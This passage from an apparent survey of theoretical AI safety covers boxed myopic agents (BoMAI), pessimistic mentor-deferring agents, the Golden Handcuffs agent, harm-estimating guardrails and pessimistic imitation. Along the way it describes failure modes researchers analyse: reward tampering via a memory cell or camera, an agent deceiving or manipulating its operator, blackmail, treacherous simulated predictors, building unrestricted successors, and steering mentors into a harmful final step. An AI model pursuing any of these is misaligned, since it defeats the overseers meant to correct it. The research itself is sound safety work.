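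$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\Big]<\infty .$$

The mentor may still be needed indefinitely, though less and less often. For example, a schedule of $p_i=i^{-0.6}$ would satisfy the bound, and the mentor would then control about 600 of the first million episodes.

As $p_i$ shrinks, the leading hypothesis comes to predict accurately what would happen if the mentor acted and what happens when the agent acts. The agent picks the policy that looks best, so in the limit its expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than that, because people miss much of what they could learn from their observations, but this is speculation and not part of the theorem.

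### A reward stored in memory

The informal argument shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI. But the agent will act accordingly only if its leading hypothesis also implies this, and Cohen and colleagues point out a hypothesis that doesn't. The operator's number is stored in a memory cell of the computer, and someone could change that cell later. The agent may therefore believe that its reward for an episode is whatever the cell holds a year from now.

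Like the earlier hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera records, this one fits all past data until someone tampers. It also gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 60 over an episode, and the agent thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of tricking the operator into starting a process that will later write 100 ones into memory. The trick then has an expected reward of 70. BoMAI plans only with its leading hypothesis, so whether it prefers the trick depends on which hypothesis ranks first.

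The room's causal influence diagram is reassuring because no path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a good diagram doesn't by itself show that the agent will behave well, because the agent acts on its beliefs about the world, not on the diagram.

Their repair changes the prior. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two working tapes, one with $\ell$ cells and one without limit. During an episode the machine can use only the short tape, and between episodes it can use both but cannot output any rewards. The $k$-th machine with $\ell$ cells then gets a prior weight

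$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\propto\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

with a further factor that depends on $k$. A hypothesis on which this episode's reward depends on later events outside has to work out those events before it outputs the reward, so it must fit them on the short tape. The true environment can leave the outside world frozen until the episode is over. If the frozen version saves 20 cells and $\beta=1/2$, it starts with about a million times more weight, other things being equal, and data that both versions predict equally well never changes this ratio.

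A machine could also store information in its internal states. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, close this gap and fill in the factor that depends on $k$. If machine $k$ has $S_k$ states and there are $N_{S_k}$ machines with that many states, the weight is

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\propto\frac{1}{S_k^2\,N_{S_k}}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2S_k}.$$

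Doubling the number of states now carries the same penalty as adding a cell. The paper also proves that this prior has finite entropy, which the result about the mentor requires.

### Why the leading hypothesis becomes benign

A hypothesis is *benign* if its reward matches some feature of the real world, whatever actions the agent takes, and that feature doesn't depend on anything outside the room that the current episode's actions have affected. The number the operator types is such a feature, but the content of the memory cell a year later isn't.

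The theorem needs one assumption besides realisability. A hypothesis is $\varepsilon$-accurate if it gives every event in the agent's entire future, under the agent's actual policy, a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every $\varepsilon$-accurate hypothesis that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true environment $\mu$ does. The rationale is that modelling the room and its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

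The proof first shows that memory-hungry hypotheses are unlikely to lead. Let $W$ be the total prior weight of all hypotheses that need more memory than $\mu$, and let $\rho$ be their weighted average. One of them can lead after a history $h$ only if

$$\frac{\rho(h)}{\mu(h)}\ge\frac{w(\mu)}{W}.$$

When $\mu$ generates the history, the expected value of the left side never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. The right side grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. If $\beta$ is small enough to make the right side 1,000, the chance that a memory-intensive hypothesis ever leads is at most 1 in 1,000.

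An earlier theorem of Hutter's adds that the leading hypothesis eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate and stays so. From then on it is accurate and, with high probability, needs no more memory than $\mu$. By the assumption, no hypothesis with both properties can fail to be benign. Therefore

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\mu^{\pi^B}\big[\text{from some episode on, }\hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is always benign}\big]=1,$$

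where $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's policy, including the episodes that the mentor controls.

The required penalty may be extreme. Suppose the factor for the true environment's machine is $2^{-1000}$, a natural value if the machine takes 1,000 bits to describe. With the simpler form of the prior, guaranteeing the 1-in-1,000 bound requires $\beta$ to be below about $2^{-1010}$. The agent then needs more than 1,000 bits of evidence to favour a model that uses one more cell of memory, so it would keep using crude models for a very long time. A milder penalty might work in practice, but the proof doesn't show this.

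### Evidence for the assumption

Cohen and colleagues tested a much simpler claim, that larger environments take more memory to model. They used data from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of learning programs on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they selected the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. Their proxies were the width of the network's widest hidden layer for memory and the number of variables describing the task's state for the size of the environment.

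Width tends to rise with the number of variables. The network for a pendulum with 3 variables had a width of 8, and the one for a two-legged walker with 24 variables had a width of 400. But the network for a harder course with the same 24-variable walker had a width of 1,600, while those for tasks with 6, 8 and 11 variables all had a width of 64. Programmers chose these widths for convenience, and probably few of them were looking for the smallest network that would work.

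The survey also compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption compares a room on its own with the same room and its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues found no data on environments nested in this way. They say the survey suggests that the question can be tested experimentally, but doesn't settle it. No such survey could, because the assumption covers *every* accurate hypothesis that is not benign, and one compact exception could break the proof.

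A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggests that an exception might arise from reused computation. Predicting the operator's rewards may require modelling how the operator imagines the future outside, and a hypothesis could reuse that work to model the actual future. Cohen answers that the two computations are unlikely to overlap perfectly. They were discussing the early version, which penalised computing time, but the same worry applies to memory.

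### Objections and replies

Cohen paid out $365 in prizes for criticism of that early version. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the agent gives answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Another commenter argued that a capable agent would manipulate the operator whenever it expected less than full reward, so the setup could never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. The door rule can also distort answers. Wei Dai, another prizewinner, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The agent would say no even if the truth were yes, because a yes would make the operator leave.

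Cohen's main reply was that a deceptive agent with no goals outside the box leaves people free to experiment. A cancer researcher could test the agent's proposal, find that it fails, and judge the next one better. The researcher could also spend an episode asking for the best argument against the proposal. Dai answered that this argument would be just as optimised for persuasion, so one would need counterarguments to the counterarguments, and their number grows exponentially. Cohen conceded the exponential growth but expected the operators' judgement to improve along the way.

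The 2021 paper adds two variants that address this problem. In one, two agents in the same room argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent tries to improve the operator's forecasts. At the end of each episode the operator states a probability $q$ for some event, and the agent's score is $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. If the event happens, moving the operator's forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from about −0.69 to −0.11. The agent could gain by rigging the outcome, so Cohen and colleagues have it predict the record of outcomes as something its actions cannot affect. They still keep the agent in the box, where it can't replace the operator with a better forecaster.

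Dai also worried about side effects that nobody intends. To get high rewards, the agent might talk the operator into a world view that calls for generosity towards it. The operator might then spread this view outside, and persuasive but bad ideas could permanently damage civilisation. Cohen thought this unlikely when nothing is optimising for it, and proposed changing the setup whenever an operator came out manipulated. Dai replied that if some forms of manipulation are catastrophic, blocking forms one at a time and trying again makes the agent more likely to find a catastrophic one eventually. They didn't reach agreement. The theorem doesn't rule out such side effects, since a hypothesis can be benign while the actions it recommends have terrible ones. Cohen adopted the word "unambitious" after Dai objected to calling the agent itself benign.

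Cohen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause harm outside the box unless it gets full reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat. But it can act outside the box only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

Dai won the largest prize, $120, for a harmful hypothesis with a short description, an instance of a general problem with universal priors. A short program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could predict BoMAI's observations well enough for the program to become BoMAI's leading hypothesis, then change their predictions to manipulate the agent. Cohen replied that simulating beings who predict well and then turn treacherous takes more computation than just predicting well. Dai and Christiano answered that the beings could invent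 fast methods of prediction that would take far more bits to write out directly. The later memory penalty doesn't obviously exclude them either, because they could think between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised, and keep only a compact predictor on the short tape.

### The early episodes

Christiano pointed out that the theorem would allow such beings to cause trouble any finite number of times. He also doubted that the theorem needed the special prior. If the agent acts on the memory-cell hypothesis and the tampering fails, the hypothesis loses weight, so the agent can make only finitely many such attempts. Cohen replied that the prior is meant to make the agent drop the hypothesis without testing it. But the formal statement doesn't distinguish an agent that never tries to tamper from one that tries a thousand times and then stops. It also assumes that nobody has actually tampered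 with the computer.

The bound on hypotheses that use too much memory holds for the agent's whole life, but the theorem does not limit how long the leading hypothesis takes to become accurate. Until then, that hypothesis may use little memory and still wrongly imply that events outside the box affect the current reward. Letting the mentor control the first thousand episodes would not remove this period because, as Cohen notes, the agent must also learn to predict the consequences of its own actions accurately, and it starts to observe those only when it takes over.

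Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger is small. They expect the agent to learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this on purpose, and to learn it well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

*MONA* (2025) has since used short horizons to train agents, which removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. It offers no guarantee even if optimisation is perfect, because a strategy chosen for its immediate reward may still happen to be harmful in the long run.

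## Agents that assume the worst and defer to a mentor

BoMAI depends on a sealed room, and its theorem doesn't cover the early episodes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that needs no sealed room and has a safety guarantee for its whole life. Nobody can list every catastrophe to forbid in a complicated world, so the agent avoids causing anything that has never happened before, good or bad, unless a mentor does it first.

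### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

The agent keeps Bayesian weights on a countable class of environments, as AIXI does, but it doesn't average over them. At each step it takes the hypotheses with the highest current weights, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$. The agent then follows the policy that does best under the worst hypothesis in the set:

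$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

For example, suppose a delivery robot can stick to its usual route or switch to a shortcut over an old bridge.

| Hypothesis | Current weight | Value of the usual route | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$: the bridge is sound | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $\nu_2$: the bridge is slow | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
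| $\nu_3$: the bridge collapses | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

AIXI would average the last column, get about 0.87, and take the shortcut. With $\beta=0.95$ the pessimistic agent takes it too, because $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ already hold 98 per cent of the weight and the worse of them still gives the shortcut a value of 0.7. With $\beta=0.99$ the set must also include $\nu_3$, so the worst-case value of the shortcut is 0 and the robot keeps to its usual route.

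$\beta$ has to stay below 1 because a rich class contains hypotheses under which the agent can never earn a reward. If the agent took all of them into account, every policy would have a worst-case value of 0.

### Asking the mentor

The robot with $\beta=0.99$ will never test the bridge, so someone else must. At each step the agent draws one environment at random according to its weights. It also draws one model of the mentor, using a second set of weights that it updates whenever it sees the mentor act. Let $X$ be the value of that mentor's policy in that environment, $Y$ the worst-case value of the agent's own policy, and $Z$ a random positive number, for instance uniform between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the next action if

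$$X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0 .$$

Suppose the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to favour the shortcut or the usual route. If it draws $\nu_1$ and a mentor who takes the shortcut, then $X=0.9$ and $Y=0.6$, so it defers when $Z$ is below 0.3, which happens with probability 0.15. Over all possible draws, the chance of deferring is about 7 per cent. If the mentor then crosses the bridge safely, $\nu_3$ drops out, after which the robot can take the shortcut by itself. If the mentor avoids the bridge, the robot learns this and gradually stops asking.

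Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero and that, in the limit, the agent's value is at least the mentor's. Besides realisability, the proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among the agent's models and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number. This lower bound ensures that $Y=0$ only finitely often.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an environment model and a mentor model keep a positive weight and together keep predicting clearly more reward than the agent gets. The agent then keeps sampling them and deferring, so it keeps observing the results of the mentor's policy. Eventually, for any fixed $k$, every hypothesis in the top set predicts the next $k$ steps of that policy well. If the policy did better within those steps, its worst-case value would be higher than the agent's, and the agent would adopt it. The predicted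 advantage must therefore lie more than $k$ steps ahead, where discounting makes it negligible once $k$ is large.

This result gives no bound on how long the agent takes. Like asymptotic optimality, it also does not count earlier damage, because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Protection against ruin has to come from the separate safety theorem.

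### Why the agent respects precedent

An event $E$ is any set of histories ending in an action, such as those in which the robot has just driven onto the railway line. Let $\mu_E$ be a hypothesis that agrees with the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Write $c_E=w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$ for the ratio of their prior weights. Cohen and Hutter's theorem is

$$\Pr\big[\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E\big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

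Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict exactly the same things, so Bayes' rule can't change the ratio of their weights. $\mu_E$ always has $c_E$ times the current weight of $\mu$. The hypotheses outside the top set hold less than $1-\beta$ of the weight between them, so $\mu_E$ must be inside it whenever

$$c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t})>1-\beta .$$

While this holds, any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, then $Y=0$ and the mentor chooses. Either way the agent doesn't cause $E$.

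The guarantee can therefore fail only if the true environment's weight ever falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$. This is unlikely, because the expected value of $1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$ never increases when $\mu$ generates the data. As in the proof about BoMAI, such a quantity has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever growing to $c$ times its starting value. Setting $c=c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ gives the theorem.

The hypothesis $\mu_E$ closely resembles the threat of hell in the dogmatic prior, where a designer had to give one particular threat 90 per cent of the weight. Here the class contains such a threat for every simple enough event, and a tiny weight is enough because the agent attends to the worst case. The designers only need a class that contains $\mu_E$, so they don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter construct such a class by taking all environments within some limit on computing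 time and memory. If the class is everything a program can simulate in polynomial time, it contains a threat for every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

$E$ must appear in the agent's own history at the moment of the action. To cover a disaster that unfolds years later, $E$ must be a different event, such as "the agent has just done something that will probably kill people". The theorem also applies to that event if a program within the limits can recognise it, but $c_E$ may be far smaller.

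A corollary is that, with the same probability as in the theorem, any plan has a worst-case value of 0 from the moment it causes $E$. So if nobody has yet seized a power station, the agent has no reason to seize one, even as an instrumental goal to protect its reward.

Pessimism also changes whether the agent holds the card up to the camera. Under $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, the hypothesis that reward follows the display, holding up the card loses one step's reward and gains nothing, so its value is $0.99\cdot0.6=0.594$. Leaving the camera alone is worth 0.6 under both hypotheses. A pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.99$ therefore leaves it alone as long as $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ keeps at least 1 per cent of the weight, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent held up the card once the rival hypothesis had 1.5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument informally, but add that, in the spirit of pessimism,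 readers should trust the worrying argument about tampering more than this reassuring one.

### How much pessimism the guarantee needs

Suppose the designers want at most a 1 per cent chance that the agent ever causes $E$ first, and that detecting $E$ adds 20 bits to the program for $\mu$, so $c_E=2^{-20}$. If $w(\mu)=2^{-30}$, they need

$$1-\beta\le 0.01\cdot2^{-20}\cdot2^{-30}\approx 9\times10^{-18}.$$

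Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, and using the resulting weights as the new prior. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 1/2, then $1-\beta$ could be about $5\times10^{-9}$. (The weight can't reach 1, because $\mu_E$ and its many relatives keep their share until the events they concern have happened.)

That is still extreme, because the agent would give a veto to any hypothesis with a weight above 1 in 200 million. Also, 20 bits is a short description for a catastrophe, and each further bit halves the permitted $1-\beta$.

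Cohen and Hutter's case that the agent would still be useful is informal. An agent with $\beta=0.99$ should be able to exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99 per cent certain, and they think people very often miss such patterns. But even in the favourable calculation, $\beta$ is 99.9999995 per cent, and nobody has shown that people miss many patterns that certain. If they don't, the agent may be safe only at a level of pessimism where it improves little on its mentor.

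### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar guarantee for an agent that averages over its hypotheses in the ordinary way. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses may also predict a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain by trying anything new. They call it the Golden Handcuffs agent, after the term for pay so generous that an employee won't risk losing it.

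Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step and considers a scheme that would give $-L$ per step forever with probability $p$, and 1 per step forever otherwise. The scheme's expected reward per step is $1-(L+1)p$. With $L=1{,}000$, this exceeds 0.6 only if $p$ is below about 1 in 2,500. With $L=2^{20}$, roughly a million, $p$ must be below about 1 in 2.6 million.

The agent hands control to a mentor in two cases. For safety, it lets a mentor take the next action if the highest value it can expect is $-1$ or less. To learn, at step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

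Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate of learning. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, they bound the expected number of steps up to time $T$ at which some mentor with a reasonable chance of selection would do better than the agent by at least $\varepsilon$. This number grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so the fraction of such steps tends to zero. They describe this as regret of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. The comparison again starts from the agent's own history.

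The learning stretches become rare slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem's schedule gives the mentors about 70 per cent of steps around step one million, 26 per cent around step one billion and 4 per cent around step one trillion.

### Novelty and short descriptions

The safety proof uses a measure of novelty called stopping complexity, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced. In *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain it with directions for a driver. Telling the driver to take the $N$th exit requires about $\log N$ bits. "The first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't yet know that the bridge comes next.

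In the same way, the stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly at its end, without reading further. An ordinary moment in a long routine usually has a high stopping complexity, because the program has to count to it. The first moment something new happens has a low stopping complexity, because the program only has to check for that thing.

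Any such program yields a hypothesis in which the world continues as before until the program halts, and the reward is $-L$ forever after. Under the universal prior, disaster therefore has probability at least $2^{-S-c}$ after a history with stopping complexity $S$, where the constant $c$ depends only on the universal machine. The agent's value is at most $1-(L+1)2^{-S-c}$, which is $-1$ or less if $L$ is large enough.

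Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that tests whether $E$ has just occurred. A program can wait for the first occurrence of $E$ using only slightly more bits. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C},$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $E$, the optimising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. It acts only when some action has a value above $-1$, and an action that causes $E$ for the first time doesn't. There is no failure probability, and $w(\mu)$ doesn't appear. If a mentor causes $E$, the agent hands over control at the next step as well, so a mentor can respond to the emergency or shut the agent down.

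A single precedent may not be enough to free the agent. The optimising policy can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If $L$ is a million times the minimum for $E$, then $E$ must happen roughly 6,500 times before the agent can do it unaided.

### The cost of a large imagined loss

A larger $L$ protects against more complicated events, but it also lets smaller doubts trigger the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger fires, over the agent's entire life, is at most

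$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} .$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $w(\mu)=2^{-30}$, this gives the following limits.

| $L$ | Longest test for $E$ that the theorem covers | Limit on expected safety deferrals | Time this would take at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ | $20-C$ bits | $2\times10^{9}$ | 69 years |
| $2^{40}$ | $40-C$ bits | $2\times10^{15}$ | 72 million years |
| $2^{100}$ | $100-C$ bits | $3\times10^{33}$ | $8\times10^{25}$ years |

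These are upper limits, and the agent might defer far less. They are also finite, so safety deferrals eventually become a negligible share of its actions if the agent runs forever. But a test for "a person has been hurt", written as a program that reads camera images, would surely need more than 100 bits, and $C$ could use up much of the allowance.

The learning guarantee also weakens as $L$ grows, because its full form contains a term proportional to $L^2T^{2/3}$. With $L=2^{20}$, the same $w(\mu)$ and a single mentor, the bound is no better than the trivial bound until about step $10^{42}$. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some setting of $L$ is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

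### Harmless novelty and the mentor's last step

Both agents treat everything new as a possible disaster. If no mentor has ever beaten a certain chess program, beating it is a simple unprecedented event, and an agent cautious enough to avoid comparably simple disasters would also avoid winning. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this can block superhuman performance, and suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. A time step can also count as new. "Step $2^{40}$" is a much shorter description than most step numbers of that size have, so with a large enough $L$ the agent would hand over control at that step even if nothing else were new.

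The agent can still outdo its mentor by doing familiar things more often. Cohen and Hutter give an example with two actions, heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between them, so it earns 3/4 on average. In the limit, the agent's value must be at least 3/4 at every step, including those where it is about to choose tails. Strict alternation falls short of this, because with $\gamma=0.9$ a sequence that starts with tails and then alternates is worth only 0.737. The agent therefore has to choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever $\beta$ is.

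Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the choices come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the bias. With the agent in charge, the observer is certain to become that sure if the suspected bias is small enough. So raising $\beta$ doesn't make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor. The difference is welcome here because heads gives more reward.

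The example also shows a gap in the protection: the agent can create a situation in which the mentor causes an event that the mentor alone would almost never have caused. "The observer has just become 99 per cent sure" is itself a simple event, so if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly won't be the first to cause it. Yet the event is certain to happen, so both theorems can hold only if the mentor usually makes the final choice. The agent brings the tally one step short of the threshold and avoids the last step, but sooner or later it defers and the mentor's coin comes up heads.

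This is harmless with a coin, but an agent could also drive a lorry fast down a mountain road, where each moment resembles the one before, and hand the wheel to its mentor just before a bend. If the mentor crashes, then under the theorem the crash counts as the mentor's action. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their guarantee depends on mentors never causing a bad event, even when they take over in a situation that others have created. It is therefore not enough to trust a mentor to act safely when they have been in control from the start.

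A related corollary has the same weakness. Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would have *no* chance of taking, if a program within the limits can tell which actions those are. A human mentor, though, has some small chance of doing almost anything. (Researchers have also applied this kind of pessimism to imitating the mentor directly.)

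The agent might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open and note that a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. If no mentor had ever written a program, writing one would be unprecedented, and the agent would avoid it. But mentors who write and run programs every day set a precedent, and a short test may not distinguish a dangerous program from the rest.

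### Learning which actions are safe

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a stronger guarantee about reward under much narrower assumptions. The guarantee bounds regret, which includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. The agent considers only a finite number $N$ of hypotheses, each describing both a world with finitely many states and an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and always has at least a small chance of taking the best one.

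Suppose that in the current state the advisor would choose between actions $a$ and $b$ under one hypothesis, and between $a$ and $c$ under another. The agent can take $a$ because it is safe under both. Under the second hypothesis, a sane advisor would never choose $b$, so $b$ might be a trap, and an agent that wants to take it delegates to the advisor instead. If the advisor then chooses $b$, the second hypothesis is refuted, and the agent may take $b$ itself in future. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

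On a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the regret bound ten times smaller and allows ten times as many delegations. The advisor can be mediocre. An advisor that chooses at random among safe actions counts as sane, and the agent still learns which action is best. But the regret bound also grows like $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound is useless unless $1-\gamma$ is below about $10^{-18}$, even if all its other factors equal 1, and it can't handle a class as large as AIXI's.

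With finitely many states, the agent can eventually ask about each of them, whereas a real robot never sees exactly the same state twice. The difference matters because, without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could always avoid one (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024). This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, because their bound isn't worst-case and weakens as $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ shrink.

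*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) assumes local generalisation, which means that the right action in one state is a good guide to similar states. Under this assumption, it proves that an agent in a world with infinitely many states and irreversible errors can approach its mentor's average reward, counted from the start, while asking for help less and less often. The regret over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the average regret after a million steps is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, so the bound would be of little use for a robot that compared raw images.

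### Estimating harm instead of novelty

An agent that could tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty wouldn't have to avoid both. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail needs a source of information about what counts as harm, and they leave finding one to future work.

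They compare the candidate theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates goes wrong if the correct member is in a minority. Taking the highest estimate is safe but lets any one member, however unreasonable, block everything. As a compromise, they rank the theories by current weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

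| Theory | Current weight | Share of the weight down to this row | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

With $\alpha=0.05$, the guardrail keeps A, B and C, and its cautious estimate of the chance of harm is 50 per cent. The weighted average is about 8 per cent, so a 10 per cent limit would block the action under the cautious estimate but allow it under the average.

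Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cautious estimate never falls below the true chance of harm at any step. The proof uses the same limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall as the precedent theorem, so it has the same numerical problem. For $\delta=0.01$ and a prior weight of $2^{-30}$, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-11}$. When observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually dominates and a simpler rule works, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations that takes. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also doesn't produce such data.

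Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. The agent had to learn which features of an arm raised its reward, and the machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold. With $\alpha$ near 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even in this small problem, where the true theory was certain to be among the candidates, the setting that made the guardrail reliably safe also made the agent nearly useless. They list how to limit overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

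The guardrail also has a version of the camera problem. One theory may predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the system *records* harm. No data can distinguish them while the recording works, and with a small enough $\alpha$ the guardrail will probably keep both. It can therefore block a first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm. If the recording ever fails anyway, the false records become evidence for the theory about records, and the theory the designers wanted loses weight, perhaps a lot.

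## Imitating people and limiting how far an agent departs from them

The agents in the previous section look for rewarding plans and use pessimism to rule out dangerous ones. An imitator instead predicts what a person would do and does that. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue for this approach in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, so it would be a bad imitator. The argument is weaker if people give the imitator powers that nobody has ever had, because there are no data on what a person would do with them.

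Most objections concern goals that might arise inside a good predictor. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting people well requires decisions about what to think about, that the part of the program making these decisions would have accurate prediction as its goal, and that controlling the world would serve this goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model in which its choices affect only that computation explains all its experience, and is simpler than a model in which they also affect the outside world. They conclude that it would have no reason to think it could take control of anything.

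They also answer the argument about simulated beings from the discussion of BoMAI. They think a hypothesis in which such beings pick a world to manipulate and reproduce its data is more complicated than one that directly specifies a world from the same range. Christiano, who proposed the argument, has not clearly accepted this.

### Averaging the models or taking the minimum

Let $\tau$ be the mentor's policy, and let $\sigma$ range over a countable class of models of the mentor. A Bayesian imitator chooses each action with its average probability under the current weights:

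$$\bar\tau(a\mid h)=\sum_{\sigma}w(\sigma\mid h)\,\sigma(a\mid h).$$

While the mentor acts, the limit on lifetime prediction error from the first section also applies here, with $w(\tau)$ in place of $w(\mu)$. It doesn't apply once the imitator acts for itself, because one mistake can lead to a situation the mentor would never have got into. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, so mistakes have no lasting effect.

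Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do without restarts. Their imitator selects its leading models with the guardrail's rule from the previous section, where a smaller $\alpha$ lets in more models. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any leading model gives it:

$$\underline\tau(a\mid h)=\min_{\sigma\text{ leading}}\sigma(a\mid h),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a\underline\tau(a\mid h).$$

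If the models disagree, these minimum probabilities sum to less than one. With the remaining probability $\theta$, the imitator asks the mentor to choose the action.

Suppose an imitator deals with a client who hasn't paid a bill, and $\alpha=0.01$, so that all three models below count as leading.

| | Current weight | Send a reminder | Phone | Threaten to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
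| Model B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian imitator | | 0.715 | 0.27 | 0.015 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The Bayesian imitator threatens to sue 1.5 per cent of the time, even if the mentor never would. The pessimistic imitator never makes the threat itself, and asks the mentor 40 per cent of the time. If model C is correct, the mentor can make the threat.

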